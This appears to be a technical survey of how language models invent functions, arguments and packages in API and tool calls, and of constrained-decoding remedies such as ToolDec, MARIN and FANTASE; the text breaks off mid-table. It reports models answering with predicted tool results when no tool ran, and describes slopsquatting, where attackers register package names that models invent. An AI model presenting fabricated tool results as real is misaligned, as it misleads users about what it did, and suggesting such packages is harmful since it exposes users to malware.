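# Faithfulness of language-model API calls to their documentation: invented arguments, constrained decoding and its costs

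## API calls, their documentation and how a decoder can be held to it

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other software. An API call is a request that names a function, or a web address that plays the same role (an endpoint), and passes arguments to it. Programmers used to write nearly all of these calls by hand while consulting the documentation. Large language models now write many of them, either as code or as tool calls, which are API calls that a model emits in a set format for another program to run.

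OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the usual arrangement. A developer sends the model a prompt and a list of functions. The model returns a tool call, the developer's program executes it and sends back the result, and the model then writes its reply or makes another call. The model produces only the text of the call, which has to agree with the functions' documentation. Ordinary text generation does not ensure this, and models sometimes use functions, arguments or values that the documentation does not contain.

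### One function and five ways to get it wrong

The part of the documentation that a program can check is the schema: function names, argument names, types, required fields and permitted values. Tool-calling services commonly express it in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in JSON, the text format of braces, quotation marks and name-value pairs that web services exchange. Take a weather function, `get_forecast`, that requires a city and accepts an optional unit:

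```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get tomorrow's weather forecast for a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city":  {"type": "string"},
      "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["city"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The line about additional properties is needed because JSON Schema allows unlisted properties by default, according to its *object* reference page. Without that line, a call with an invented argument would count as valid. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the line before they will enforce a schema strictly. OpenAI also makes developers mark every field as required, so an optional argument like `units` has to accept an explicit null instead.

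A faithful call uses only what the documentation defines and supplies everything it requires. `get_forecast(city="Lyon", units="celsius")` is faithful, and so is `get_forecast(city="Lyon")`. These are not:

| Call | Error |
|---|---|
| `get_weather_forecast(city="Lyon")` | unknown function |
| `get_forecast(city="Lyon", days=3)` | unknown argument |
| `get_forecast(city="Lyon", units="kelvin")` | value outside the list |
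| `get_forecast(city=69001)` | wrong type (a number, here a postcode, in place of a string) |
| `get_forecast(units="celsius")` | missing required argument |

Both `days` and `kelvin` are hallucinated arguments. The term covers undocumented argument names and values outside a documented closed list.

Real errors look much like the made-up ones. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) reports that an agent wrote `show_assigned_departments` instead of the documented name, `cansee_assigned_department`. In *Syntax Error-Free and Generalizable Tool Use for LLMs via Finite-State Decoding*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a model that had to produce a random QR code and passed a video's ID in `is_id`, an argument the QR function does not have. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use* page, a booking function that expects the number 2 may receive "2" as a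 string, or "two", without strict tool use.

Such errors are easy to catch once the model has written the call. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gives a checker of about twenty lines. It looks up the function name, rejects any argument that the schema does not declare, rejects the call if a required argument is missing, and checks each value against its type, list or range. Other researchers classify errors differently, and some include errors that span more than one call. According to the summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the ToolScan benchmark has seven error types, including making too few calls and needlessly repeating the same call.

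### Agreement with the documentation, agreement with the request

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lyon, in Fahrenheit, and the model emits `get_forecast(city="London", units="celsius")`. The function and both arguments exist, `"London"` is a string, and `"celsius"` is an allowed value. The call passes every check above and is faithful to the documentation, but both values are wrong for the user's request.

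No improvement to the checker will fix this, because the schema holds no information about what the user wanted. Iyer makes the point formally for calls that name one function but carry the arguments of another. A schema check accepts such a call whenever the arguments satisfy the named function's schema. In a test with 400 scripted calls of this type, 61 passed. On a second catalogue, whose functions had fewer field names in common, the share dropped from about 15% to 1.5%, so it probably depends more on the catalogue than on the error.

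A schema check can also miss a call to the wrong function. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) distinguishes a plausible tool name that does not exist from an existing tool that does a similar but different job, such as `send_sms` when the user wanted an email. The check rejects the made-up name but accepts the call to `send_sms`.

Invented values are less visible because the schema permits them, even though nothing in the request or context supports them. If the user only asks "Will I need a coat tomorrow?" and the model fills in `city="Paris"`, the call is valid because the required field contains a string, but the model should have asked where the user was. Wrong values in general are common. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which looks for signs of tool-call errors in models' internal activity, finds that most of the models it covers consistently produce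 them. A schema would presumably let many of these through, since so many arguments are free text.

The two kinds of agreement also come apart in the other direction. `get_weather_forecast(city="Lyon")` is an invalid call that expresses the user's wish perfectly well.

### How a model writes a call

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Token boundaries don't always match those of names. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the function name `square` takes two tokens, `sq` and `uare`.

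To get the next token, a program runs the model once over the text so far. This run, called a forward pass, takes most of the generation time. It produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one (*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, 2025). A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

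The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "Once upon a time", which greedy choice continues with a young girl in a small village and sampling continues with rivers that run backwards. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each, and retains the few with the highest overall probability.

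That overall probability is the product of the token probabilities. If a call has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole call has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Beam search can therefore drop a token that was probable by itself but led to improbable continuations, while greedy choice keeps every token it has picked.

### The masking loop

All of these rules work on any probability distribution over tokens. Constrained decoding makes use of this and changes the distribution before the rule applies, blocking every token that would break a stated constraint. The constraint usually takes the form of a grammar, a formal set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and software can derive the grammar from a schema. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, and Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025),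 in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe essentially the same loop:

1. A checker receives the text generated so far.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, the checker works out whether the text plus that token could still become a valid call. The result is the mask, a list of allowed and blocked tokens.
3. The model does its forward pass and yields the usual probabilities. This does not depend on the mask, so the two computations can run side by side.
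4. The decoder sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to one.
5. The decoding rule picks a token, and the loop starts over. It ends when the rule picks the end-of-text token, which the mask allows only once the call is complete.

In symbols, let *x* be the text so far, *P(a | x)* the model's probability for token *a*, and *V(x)* the set of tokens that the mask allows. The new probability is

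$$
\tilde{P}(a \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{P(a \mid x)}{Z(x)} & \text{if } a \in V(x)\\[2ex]
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
\qquad\text{with}\qquad
Z(x) = \sum_{b \in V(x)} P(b \mid x).
$$

Suppose the model has written `{"city": "Lyon", "units": "` and, to keep things simple, that each unit is a single token. The probabilities might be these:

| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | After rescaling |
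|---|---|---|---|
| `metric` | 0.55 | blocked | 0 |
| `celsius` | 0.27 | allowed | 0.90 |
| `fahrenheit` | 0.03 | allowed | 0.10 |
| `kelvin` | 0.05 | blocked | 0 |
| all others together | 0.10 | blocked | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of *Z* = 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30, and dividing each one's probability by 0.30 gives the last column. The mask changes the greedy choice from `metric`, a hallucinated argument, to `celsius`, but keeps the odds between the two allowed units at nine to one. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls *Z* the feasible mass. When *Z* is small, the mask changes the model's choices considerably.

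The mask blocks much more at some points in a call than at others. After an opening brace, a general JSON grammar allows a quotation mark, to begin a name, or a closing brace, for an empty object. A grammar built from the `get_forecast` schema also blocks the closing brace, because a city must come first, and this is how the method enforces required arguments. Inside the quotation marks of the city's value, nearly everything is allowed, so the mask permits London and Lyon equally.

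Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking never makes the right call less likely, provided that the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same and that the constraint admits the right call. Masking divides the probability of an allowed sequence by the product of the *Z* values along its path, and each *Z* is at most one, so the probability cannot fall. In the example, the probability of `celsius` rises from 0.27 to 0.90. If the user had wanted kelvin, which the constraint excludes, the probability of the right answer would have fallen from 0.05 to zero. Wrong answers that the constraint admits also become more likely, and the probability of `fahrenheit` more than triples.

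### Other remedies, and the reach of the guarantee

Constrained decoding has four common alternatives.

- Documentation in the prompt shows the model the schema and relies on it to comply. OpenAI does this with function definitions and bills them as input tokens.
- Retrieval searches a large body of documentation for the passages that fit the task and adds only those to the prompt.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on example calls. Maninger and colleagues left it out of their study partly because API specifications keep changing and such training soon goes out of date.
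- Checking with a retry tests the finished call and, if it fails, has the model try again.

Retrying failed calls can eliminate tool errors, but it takes time. On 68 arithmetic problems, Zhang and colleagues compared a model that went back and tried the next most probable token after a failed call with the same model under a constraint. Neither version ended with any tool errors, but the retrying version took 10.39 seconds per problem and the constrained one took 5.95. The retrying version solved 14.7% of the problems and the constrained one 13.2%, a difference of one problem.

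Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning change how likely each token is but leave every token possible. A checker can stop an invalid call from running but does not replace it with a valid one. Only constrained decoding rules out invalid output by construction. When Maninger and colleagues applied it to code for web APIs, illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero. Correctness, which they scored separately, improved but was not perfect.

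Calls are valid "by construction" only if a mask is actually applied. Iyer gave each of ten models 60 adversarial prompts, and the models named 34 nonexistent functions when they wrote their calls as free JSON text, but only 3 when they used an interface that takes a schema. Iyer describes that interface as constraining the decoder, but a working mask would have prevented those 3 calls. The service probably did not mask the output of the two small models responsible, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. OpenAI's guide similarly distinguishes strict mode from "best effort" function calling, although the developer supplies a schema in both.

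The guarantee also covers only the rules that the decoder enforces. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page lists numerical minimums and maximums among the features its strict mode cannot enforce, and a schema that contains them causes an error. One of Anthropic's examples, a flight search, works around this by listing the integers from 1 to 10 as the permitted numbers of passengers.

A mask limits which tokens can be chosen at each step, but it cannot make the text end. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering the decoding procedure, not termination or correct meaning. If generation hits its length limit at `{"city": "Ly`, the call is useless even though every token so far was legal.

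### Measures

Schema validity is the share of calls that satisfy the schema, whether or not they are the right calls. The rate of faulty calls depends on whether it is measured over prompts or over calls. In Iyer's test of the interface that takes a schema, GPT-OSS-120B made a faulty call on 2% of prompts, but 5% of its calls were faulty, because it made no call on 65% of prompts.

Call accuracy is the share of calls that match the expected function and arguments. The London call above gets full marks for schema validity and zero for call accuracy. For tasks that need several calls, *UniToolCall* (2026) reports a strict score, which is zero if any call is wrong, and a flexible score, which is the fraction of calls that are right. If one call in three is wrong, the strict score is 0 and the flexible score is 0.67. Graders also have to decide whether "Lyon, France" matches "Lyon". *UniToolCall*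 standardises the text and looks for an exact match, then falls back on a measure of textual overlap. The usual public test is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which also scores abstention, or correctly making no call when no available tool fits the request.

Latency is the time from the request to the finished call. Geng and colleagues divide it into the time to compile the grammar, the time to the first token, and the average time for each token after that. On a set of function-call schemas, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without constraints took 0.10 seconds to produce the first token and 15.4 milliseconds for each further one, or about 65 tokens per second. With Outlines, an open-source constraint engine, it took 3.65 seconds and 30.3 milliseconds, or about 33 tokens per second. At these rates, a call of 20 tokens, roughly the size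 of a `get_forecast` call, would take 0.4 seconds without constraints and 4.2 seconds with Outlines, including 3.5 seconds to compile the grammar. A service that stores compiled grammars has to compile each one only on the first request, and faster checkers reduce the remaining time. With Guidance, another engine in the same test, the 20 tokens would take slightly less time than without constraints.

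## Why models invent functions and arguments: cloud services and private libraries

A mask stops the model from writing an invented name but doesn't remove whatever led to that name. Without a mask, inventions are common. *StateMirror* (2026) covers 4,398 recorded runs of coding agents, which are models that work through programming tasks by calling tools, and reports at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of them. Such calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, which means many agents recover from them. The study covers wrong assumptions about the agent's surroundings in general, so its count probably includes more than names missing from a schema.

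Researchers have proposed several reasons why models invent functions and arguments. The function may be rare in the training data, have changed since training, or belong to private code that the model never saw. The model may use a more familiar name instead, or the documentation in the prompt may describe the wrong function. More recently, researchers have suggested that training models to reason may contribute. Experiments support only some of these explanations.

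### What an invented name can do

In Python, most inventions raise an error. This is the mild outcome, because the program stops and someone notices. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) links a missing library to a "module not found" error, a missing function to an attribute or import error, and wrong data types to a type error.

The mistake may go unnoticed when software is lenient. If a weather service had no `days` argument and ignored unknown arguments, `get_forecast(city="Lyon", days=3)` would return tomorrow's forecast with no sign that two days were missing. Some programs match an unknown name to the closest real one. Iyer tested a matcher that accepts any name within one edit of a registered tool's name, and it accepted about a third of the made-up names.

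Invented package names carry a further risk because anyone can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and waits for someone to install the package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming prompts from five recent models and checked the package names against both registries. Of 2,282 invented names, someone had registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for packages containing malware.

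*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a much higher figure. About half of 179 flags for hallucinated packages were for names that already existed on PyPI. This probably overstates the danger, because the name with the most flags is `pil`, and Python programmers correctly write `import PIL` to use the image library Pillow. Churilov had to drop 26 names from an earlier list because of this kind of mix-up.

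### Rare functions

The main evidence on rarity comes from *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024). Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues built 622 short Python tasks for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, AWS and Azure. Each task sets up a connection to a service, describes the next step in a comment and stops at `response = client.`, and the model must complete the call.

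To measure how familiar each function was, they counted its name in the AWS and Azure files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. Functions with up to 10 occurrences count as rare, those with 11 to 100 as medium, and the rest as frequent. A call is valid if it names a function that does the job and a dummy copy of that function accepts the arguments. This test is stricter than schema validity because a call to a real function that doesn't do the job fails, but it does not check whether the arguments have the right values.

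| Valid calls (%) | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8 | 52.7 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0 | 22.7 | 5.2 |

The pattern across the columns is more interesting than the scores themselves, which are out of date because the models are from 2023 and 2024. A very small model came within 15 points of GPT-4o on frequent functions but got almost nothing right on rare ones. Of GPT-4o's failures on rare functions, 53% were calls to functions that do not exist, 34% were calls to the right function with wrong arguments, and 13% were calls to some other real function.

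The result is a correlation, since nobody trained a model with and without a given function. Jain and colleagues tried to give each band a similar spread of required arguments, so rare functions should not be harder on that count, but their names may be harder to guess. CodeGemma-7B turned a test comment about the "latest upgrade details" of a deployment into `get_latest_upgrade_details`, while the real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. By contrast, the comment for the frequent function `add_user_to_group` describes adding a user to a group, which closely matches the name. If popular functions tend to have predictable names, some of the gap comes from the names and not from exposure.

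Churilov's newer study measured how often models invent packages, a related error. Its five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. An earlier study used the same prompts on models from 2023 and 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. By this measure, the best models have barely improved, but the one open model in the newer study, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) confirms that models also invent web addresses and their arguments.

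There is much less evidence on interfaces that changed after training. Jain and colleagues say that constant updates make the problem worse, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists version inconsistencies among the causes proposed in earlier work, but neither explanation comes with a test. The frequency bands can't show whether updates cause the errors, because a new function is rare almost by definition and an old one may be frequent only in its outdated form. A proper test would take functions that changed on a known date and compare models trained before and after that date.

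### Documentation that helps and documentation that misleads

If the model lacks information, the prompt can supply it. Jain and colleagues had the model write a first attempt, used that attempt to search the documentation, put the result at the top of the prompt and had the model try again. They controlled how often the search returned the right page. The figures below are for GPT-4o with one page per prompt, when the search returned the right page half the time.

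| GPT-4o, valid calls (%) | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 | 66.4 |
| Always one page | 54.6 | 53.3 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| A page only when in doubt | 94.2 | 82.0 | 55.4 | 74.6 |

Documentation raised GPT-4o's score for rare functions by 9 points and cut its score for frequent ones by 39. With a page always present, all three frequency bands ended up close to 50%, the rate at which the search found the right page. GPT-4o seems to have used whatever function the page described, even where it would have chosen correctly without the page. Smaller models showed the same pattern but lost less. StarCoder2-3B fell from 84.4% to 67.3% on frequent functions, and the search had to find the right page more than 80% of the time for the model to match its score without documentation.

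This is the best-tested cause in the group, because only the prompt changed. The remedy in the last row fetches a documentation page only if the first attempt names a function missing from the index, or if any token of the function's name had a probability below 0.8. With this remedy, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of the tasks with frequent functions and 51% of those with rare ones.

The content of the page matters too. When StarCoder2-3B always got the right page, the function name alone raised its overall score from 41.8% to 52.7%. Adding the list of required and optional arguments raised it to 86.8% and took about 53 tokens. The full documentation took 685 tokens and reached 88.8%, so most of the benefit came from the part that a schema contains.

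Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*. On 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries, retrieved documentation improved results by 83% to 220%, and example code helped more than descriptions or parameter lists. But they built each task from an example in the documentation and, in most of the experiments, left that example in the page. The model could copy the answer, so the finding about examples is hard to compare with that of Jain and colleagues.

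In *XREPOTEST* (2026), where models write tests for existing software projects, adding context also changed the mix of API errors without uniformly reducing them. In Go, models invented fewer packages, but invented methods made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Familiar names

A model may get a tool's name wrong even when the tool is in the prompt. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* attributes this to naming patterns the model learned in training, and tests the idea by renaming the tools. The model proposes 32 names for each tool from its description alone, and the method selects the one with the most close variants among the others. The theory is that a model most often repeats the patterns it has seen most often. For example, `Figlet`, which turns text into ASCII lettering, became `ascii_converter`. A lookup table translates the new name back to the real one.

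With Llama-3.1-8B, renaming the tools reduced calls to nonexistent tools by 80%. It also reduced calls to real but wrong tools, by 24% when the tools had similar functions and by 19% when they were unrelated. The descriptions and the model stayed the same, so the names must have caused many of the errors.

It is less certain that familiarity is the reason, since `ascii_converter` is also a better name than `Figlet`. In a blind comparison, human raters preferred the new name in about half of their answers and the old one in about a tenth. Names chosen by two human annotators worked nearly as well as the model's own. On tasks with similar tools, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3% with the human names and to 70.4% with the names it chose itself. A separate experiment does support the familiarity explanation. When four models were trained repeatedly on a set of tool schemas, their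 proposed names became more alike. Larger models gained less from renaming on average.

Some inventions recur across models from different companies. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, 54 of them one edit away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same public texts, or that they overapply a naming convention. JavaScript's Ember framework, for example, has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like packages but ship only inside the main package. Both explanations are plausible, but the study was not designed to test either.

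### Training models to reason

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes them more likely to invent tools. The test has 296 tools and two situations. In one, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has a single tool that is useless for the request. In both, the model should say that the tool is missing.

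The most informative experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. One version had to write out its thoughts before each call, and the other called tools directly. The data, the reward and all other settings were the same.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, useless tool (%) | Score on the training task |
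|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Hallucination also rose when the model trained only on school mathematics, so practice with tools is not the whole explanation. However, the reasoning version also learned its task much better, so training may just have changed it more. Comparing the two versions at equal task scores would help separate these effects.

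Yin and colleagues also compared existing models with and without reasoning, and the reasoning version did worse in every pair, though by widely varying amounts. With no tool available, the rate rose from 3.4% to 29.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but only from 1.0% to 4.4% for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The two versions in a pair often differ in training too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the matched experiment.

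The numbers also cover more than invented names. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the responses under instructions to count any direct answer as a hallucination, even one without a tool call. The test therefore measures abstention and does not show whether reasoning makes a model more likely to get an argument name wrong when the right tool is available.

Telling the trained model not to use tools it did not have only lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses brought it down to 55.8%, but the score on the training task dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

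Results outside tool use are mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) also finds more hallucination in reasoning models, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on what it could observe, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on cause and effect. Training a model to reason may well have different effects from having it reason for longer.

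The program around the model can also cause fabrications. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes 469 wrong answers from commercial models in runs where no tool call was executed. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The program read the final answer first and ended the run before the tool could run, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. Stopping generation after the tool request would probably have prevented most of these cases.

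### Code the model never saw

Private code is an extreme case of code that models rarely see in training. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project, half with calls to outside libraries and half with calls to the project's own functions. On average, the models hallucinated in 12.75% of the snippets that called outside libraries and 85.25% of those that called the project's own functions. When the prompt listed the valid functions, the rate for the project's own functions was still 44%. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain much of the problem, but not all of it.

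Their system, MARIN, combines better context with constrained decoding. One of their examples is a Java program in which a variable `reaction` belongs to a class `Reaction`, and the next call should be `reaction.willReact()`. CodeLlama-7B, with similar code from the project in its prompt, wrote `getReact()`, which does not exist. MARIN handles such a call in four steps:

1. It analyses the project's code without running it and collects the functions that are valid at this point.
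2. It puts them in the prompt, together with the functions that the current code calls and outlines of the related files. The outlines keep class definitions, fields and function signatures and leave out the code inside the functions.
3. It splits the valid names into tokens and merges names that begin alike into a prefix tree.
4. As the model writes the name, a mask allows only the tokens that continue a path through the tree. After the name, the mask allows either an empty pair of brackets or the start of an argument list, depending on the function.

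For four functions from the example, the tree would look roughly like this:

```text
start
├── get ── Current ── Activity
├── set ─┬─ Current ── Activity
│        └─ Re ── act
└── will ── Re ── act
```

After `get`, the only allowed token is `Current`, so the model cannot produce `getReact`. The allowed tokens have to match the ones the model would use in this position, and CodeLlama-7B starts `willReact` with a different token after `reaction.` than when the name stands alone. MARIN therefore splits the whole expression into tokens and then removes the part before the name. The published formula for the mask multiplies the scores of blocked tokens by zero. This would fail as written, because scores can be negative and a blocked token's zero would then beat an allowed token's negative score, so the code presumably excludes blocked tokens in some other way.

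The main test has 416 calls from 98 recent Java projects. These are the results for the 221 calls in the first half of a function, where the model has less code to go by:

| Model | Hallucination, plain (%) | With retrieved code (%) | With MARIN (%) | Exact match, plain (%) | Exact match, MARIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 73.3 | 67.9 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 76.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 61.1 | 43.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 67.0 |
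| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 72.9 | 56.1 | 17.6 | 21.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 59.7 | 47.1 | 11.8 | 35.7 | 81.9 |

Some hallucinations remain even when the mask allows only real functions, probably because of how Chen, Jiang and colleagues count them. For every model and method they report, the hallucination rate and the share of calls with the expected name add up to between 100% and 104%. They must therefore count nearly every call with an unexpected name as a hallucination, including calls to functions that exist. The Huawei figures probably have the same problem, so some of the 44% may be wrong choices from the list in the prompt.

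MARIN added about 0.02 seconds per call, while retrieving similar code added 0.46 to 0.71 seconds. In a further test on 109 samples from Huawei's projects, MARIN cut the hallucination rate of two of Huawei's own models by 59% on average.

Most of the improvement came from the context. Across the six models in the main test, the average exact-match rate on the group of calls in the table rose from about 25% to 76%. Adding the mask when the prompt already had the full context accounted for 9 of those 51 points.

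## Following a table of documented names: API-aware decoding, ToolDec and FANTASE

Before MARIN used a tree of valid names, three systems from 2023 and 2024 collected the valid names in advance, mostly from documentation, and restricted the model to those names while it wrote a call. The language models they used are long out of date, so the scores are useful mainly for comparisons within each study, but current engines still use the same mechanisms.

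### Counting violations, then blocking them

Wang, Jean and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations of In-Context Learning*, worked with requests to a voice assistant, such as "show my alarms for tomorrow". GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, had to turn each request into an API call. Its prompt contained ten worked examples and no documentation. They measured four kinds of violation:

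| Violation | Meaning | Share of calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | a program cannot parse the call | 0.64 |
| Function | the function does not exist | 9.80 |
| Argument | no function has an argument of this name | 3.02 |
| Association | the function does not accept this argument | 12.10 |

The kinds overlap, because a function that does not exist has no valid arguments. Some invented names followed familiar naming patterns. For a request about "wrecks to avoid on the interstate", the model wrote `GET_INFO_WRECKS`, although the prompt included the right function, `GET_INFO_TRAFFIC`. For the alarms, it wrote `SHOW_ALARMS` instead of `GET_ALARM`, which is rare in the data and did not appear among the ten examples.

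API-aware constrained decoding uses a list of functions and each function's arguments. Once the model has written a function name, it can only choose tokens that continue the name of one of that function's arguments. All four violation rates fell to zero, but the share of calls that exactly matched the expected call rose only from 22.9% to 24.2%. So at most about one in nine of the calls that had paired a function with an argument it doesn't accept became correct. The rest had valid names but still the wrong function, arguments or values.

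Calls with zero violations can still depart from the API documentation, because the four measures don't cover missing required arguments or values outside a closed list, and the lists of valid names came from the dataset's training examples, not from the documentation.

Better examples in the prompt helped far more. When Wang, Jean and colleagues picked the ten examples most similar to the request, exact matches rose to 37.7%. Adding the constraint removed the remaining violations, but exact matches stayed at 37.7%.

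The constraint also made decoding 20% slower. The same name can usually be split into tokens in several ways, and the method allowed all of them, so the program had to work out the possible token sequences during generation. The FANTASE paper later cited this slowdown as a reason for a different design.

### ToolDec: a finite-state machine for tool calls

ToolDec, the 2023 system by Zhang and colleagues, builds a finite-state machine from the tools' names and argument types. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each permitted input. It stores only its current state. In ToolDec the inputs are tokens, and the mask blocks every token for which the rule gives no next state.

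One state stands for ordinary text and allows the whole vocabulary. When the model writes a special marker, the machine moves to a state where a tool name must begin. The names form a prefix tree, or trie, like MARIN's. With four mathematical tools, `add`, `exp`, `square` and `sqrt`, the question "the side of a square is 5, what's its area?" leads to these steps:

| Text so far | Allowed next tokens | Model's choice |
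|---|---|---|
| `Its area is` | whole vocabulary | tool marker |
| tool marker | `add`, `exp`, `sq` | `sq` |
| `sq` | `uare`, `rt` | `uare` |
| `square` | `(` | `(` |
| `square(` | `+`, `-`, `1` to `9` | `5` |
| `square(5` | `0` to `9`, `)` | `)` |
| `square(5)` | whole vocabulary | |

The model still decides when to call a tool, which tool to call and what number to pass. The published machine doesn't allow a number to start with 0, so the model cannot write a plain `square(0)`. This is probably a simplification for the example, but it shows that a constraint can be stricter than the tool it describes.

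A developer can add a tool by inserting its name into the trie and attaching a small machine for its arguments. The model needs no further training. Two tools must not share a name, because they would have the same path in the trie.

Zhang and colleagues tested ToolDec on tasks that draw on more than 10,000 public web APIs. The model was ToolLLM, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to use tools, and its prompt contained documentation for the functions that a search had found. A task passed if the model reached an answer within a set number of steps. An automatic judge also compared each answer with ChatGPT's. On the harder of two task sets, the results were:

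| | Tasks with a tool error (%) | Tasks passed (%) | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM | 47 | 18 | 44 |
| ToolLLM with matching to similar names | 23 | 23 | 49 |
| ToolLLM with ToolDec | 0 | 34 | 60 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 29 | – |

On the other set, tool errors fell from 39% to zero and the pass rate rose from 32% to 42%. In both cases the pass rate rose by much less than the error rate fell, so some tasks with tool errors must have passed anyway, and others must have failed for other reasons as well. The repair in the second row, which matches an unknown name to a similar real one, sometimes picked the wrong API.

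On the 68 arithmetic problems mentioned earlier, ToolDec also beat the same model running without constraints or retries. It solved nine problems instead of seven. It also took less time per problem, 5.95 seconds instead of 7.76, probably because the constrained model wrote less useless text. In one example, the unconstrained model didn't close an argument list correctly and went on to write a new question.

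ToolDec can also be used with tools that the model never saw in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 30 of 234 tools for looking up facts, with names like `number_of_children`, and its accuracy held up when all 234 were available. On a benchmark of 55 movie-database APIs, a constrained model without documentation in its prompt chose the right sequence of calls in 23% of tasks, compared with 15% for the unconstrained model with documentation. The constrained model's prompt was 880 tokens long, and the unconstrained model's was 1,974. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for the constrained model with documentation or the unconstrained one without it, so part of the gain may have come from the shorter prompt. Choosing tools by name alone also requires descriptive names, so this approach would probably work badly for a tool called `Figlet`.

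### FANTASE: a lookup table and five punctuation marks

*FANTAstic SEquences and Where to Find Them* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to cover required arguments and fixed lists of allowed values. Its system, FANTASE, combines a constrained decoder with a small second model that chooses among finished calls. The system generates Python-style calls such as `Restaurants_1.FindRestaurants(city="Mountain View")`, where `Restaurants_1` is a package, or group of functions.

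Before generation, a program reads the API documentation with simple text patterns and stores five kinds of facts in a lookup table: the packages, the functions in each package, each function's required arguments, its optional arguments, and the permitted values of each argument. For the restaurant function, the table would contain:

```text
Restaurants_1                     functions: FindRestaurants, ...
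Restaurants_1.FindRestaurants     required:  cuisine, city
                                  optional:  price_range, has_live_music,

serves_alcohol
... cuisine                       values:    Mexican, Chinese, Indian,

American, Italian
```

If the documentation changes, the program reads it again and the new rules apply to the next call.

The decoder then needs to know which row of the table applies. It keeps track by watching for five punctuation marks, which the paper calls structural tokens. At the start of the call it allows only package names. After that, each mark triggers a lookup:

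| Mark | What has just ended | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| `.` | package name | allows only the functions of this package |
| `(` | function name | allows only the arguments of this function |
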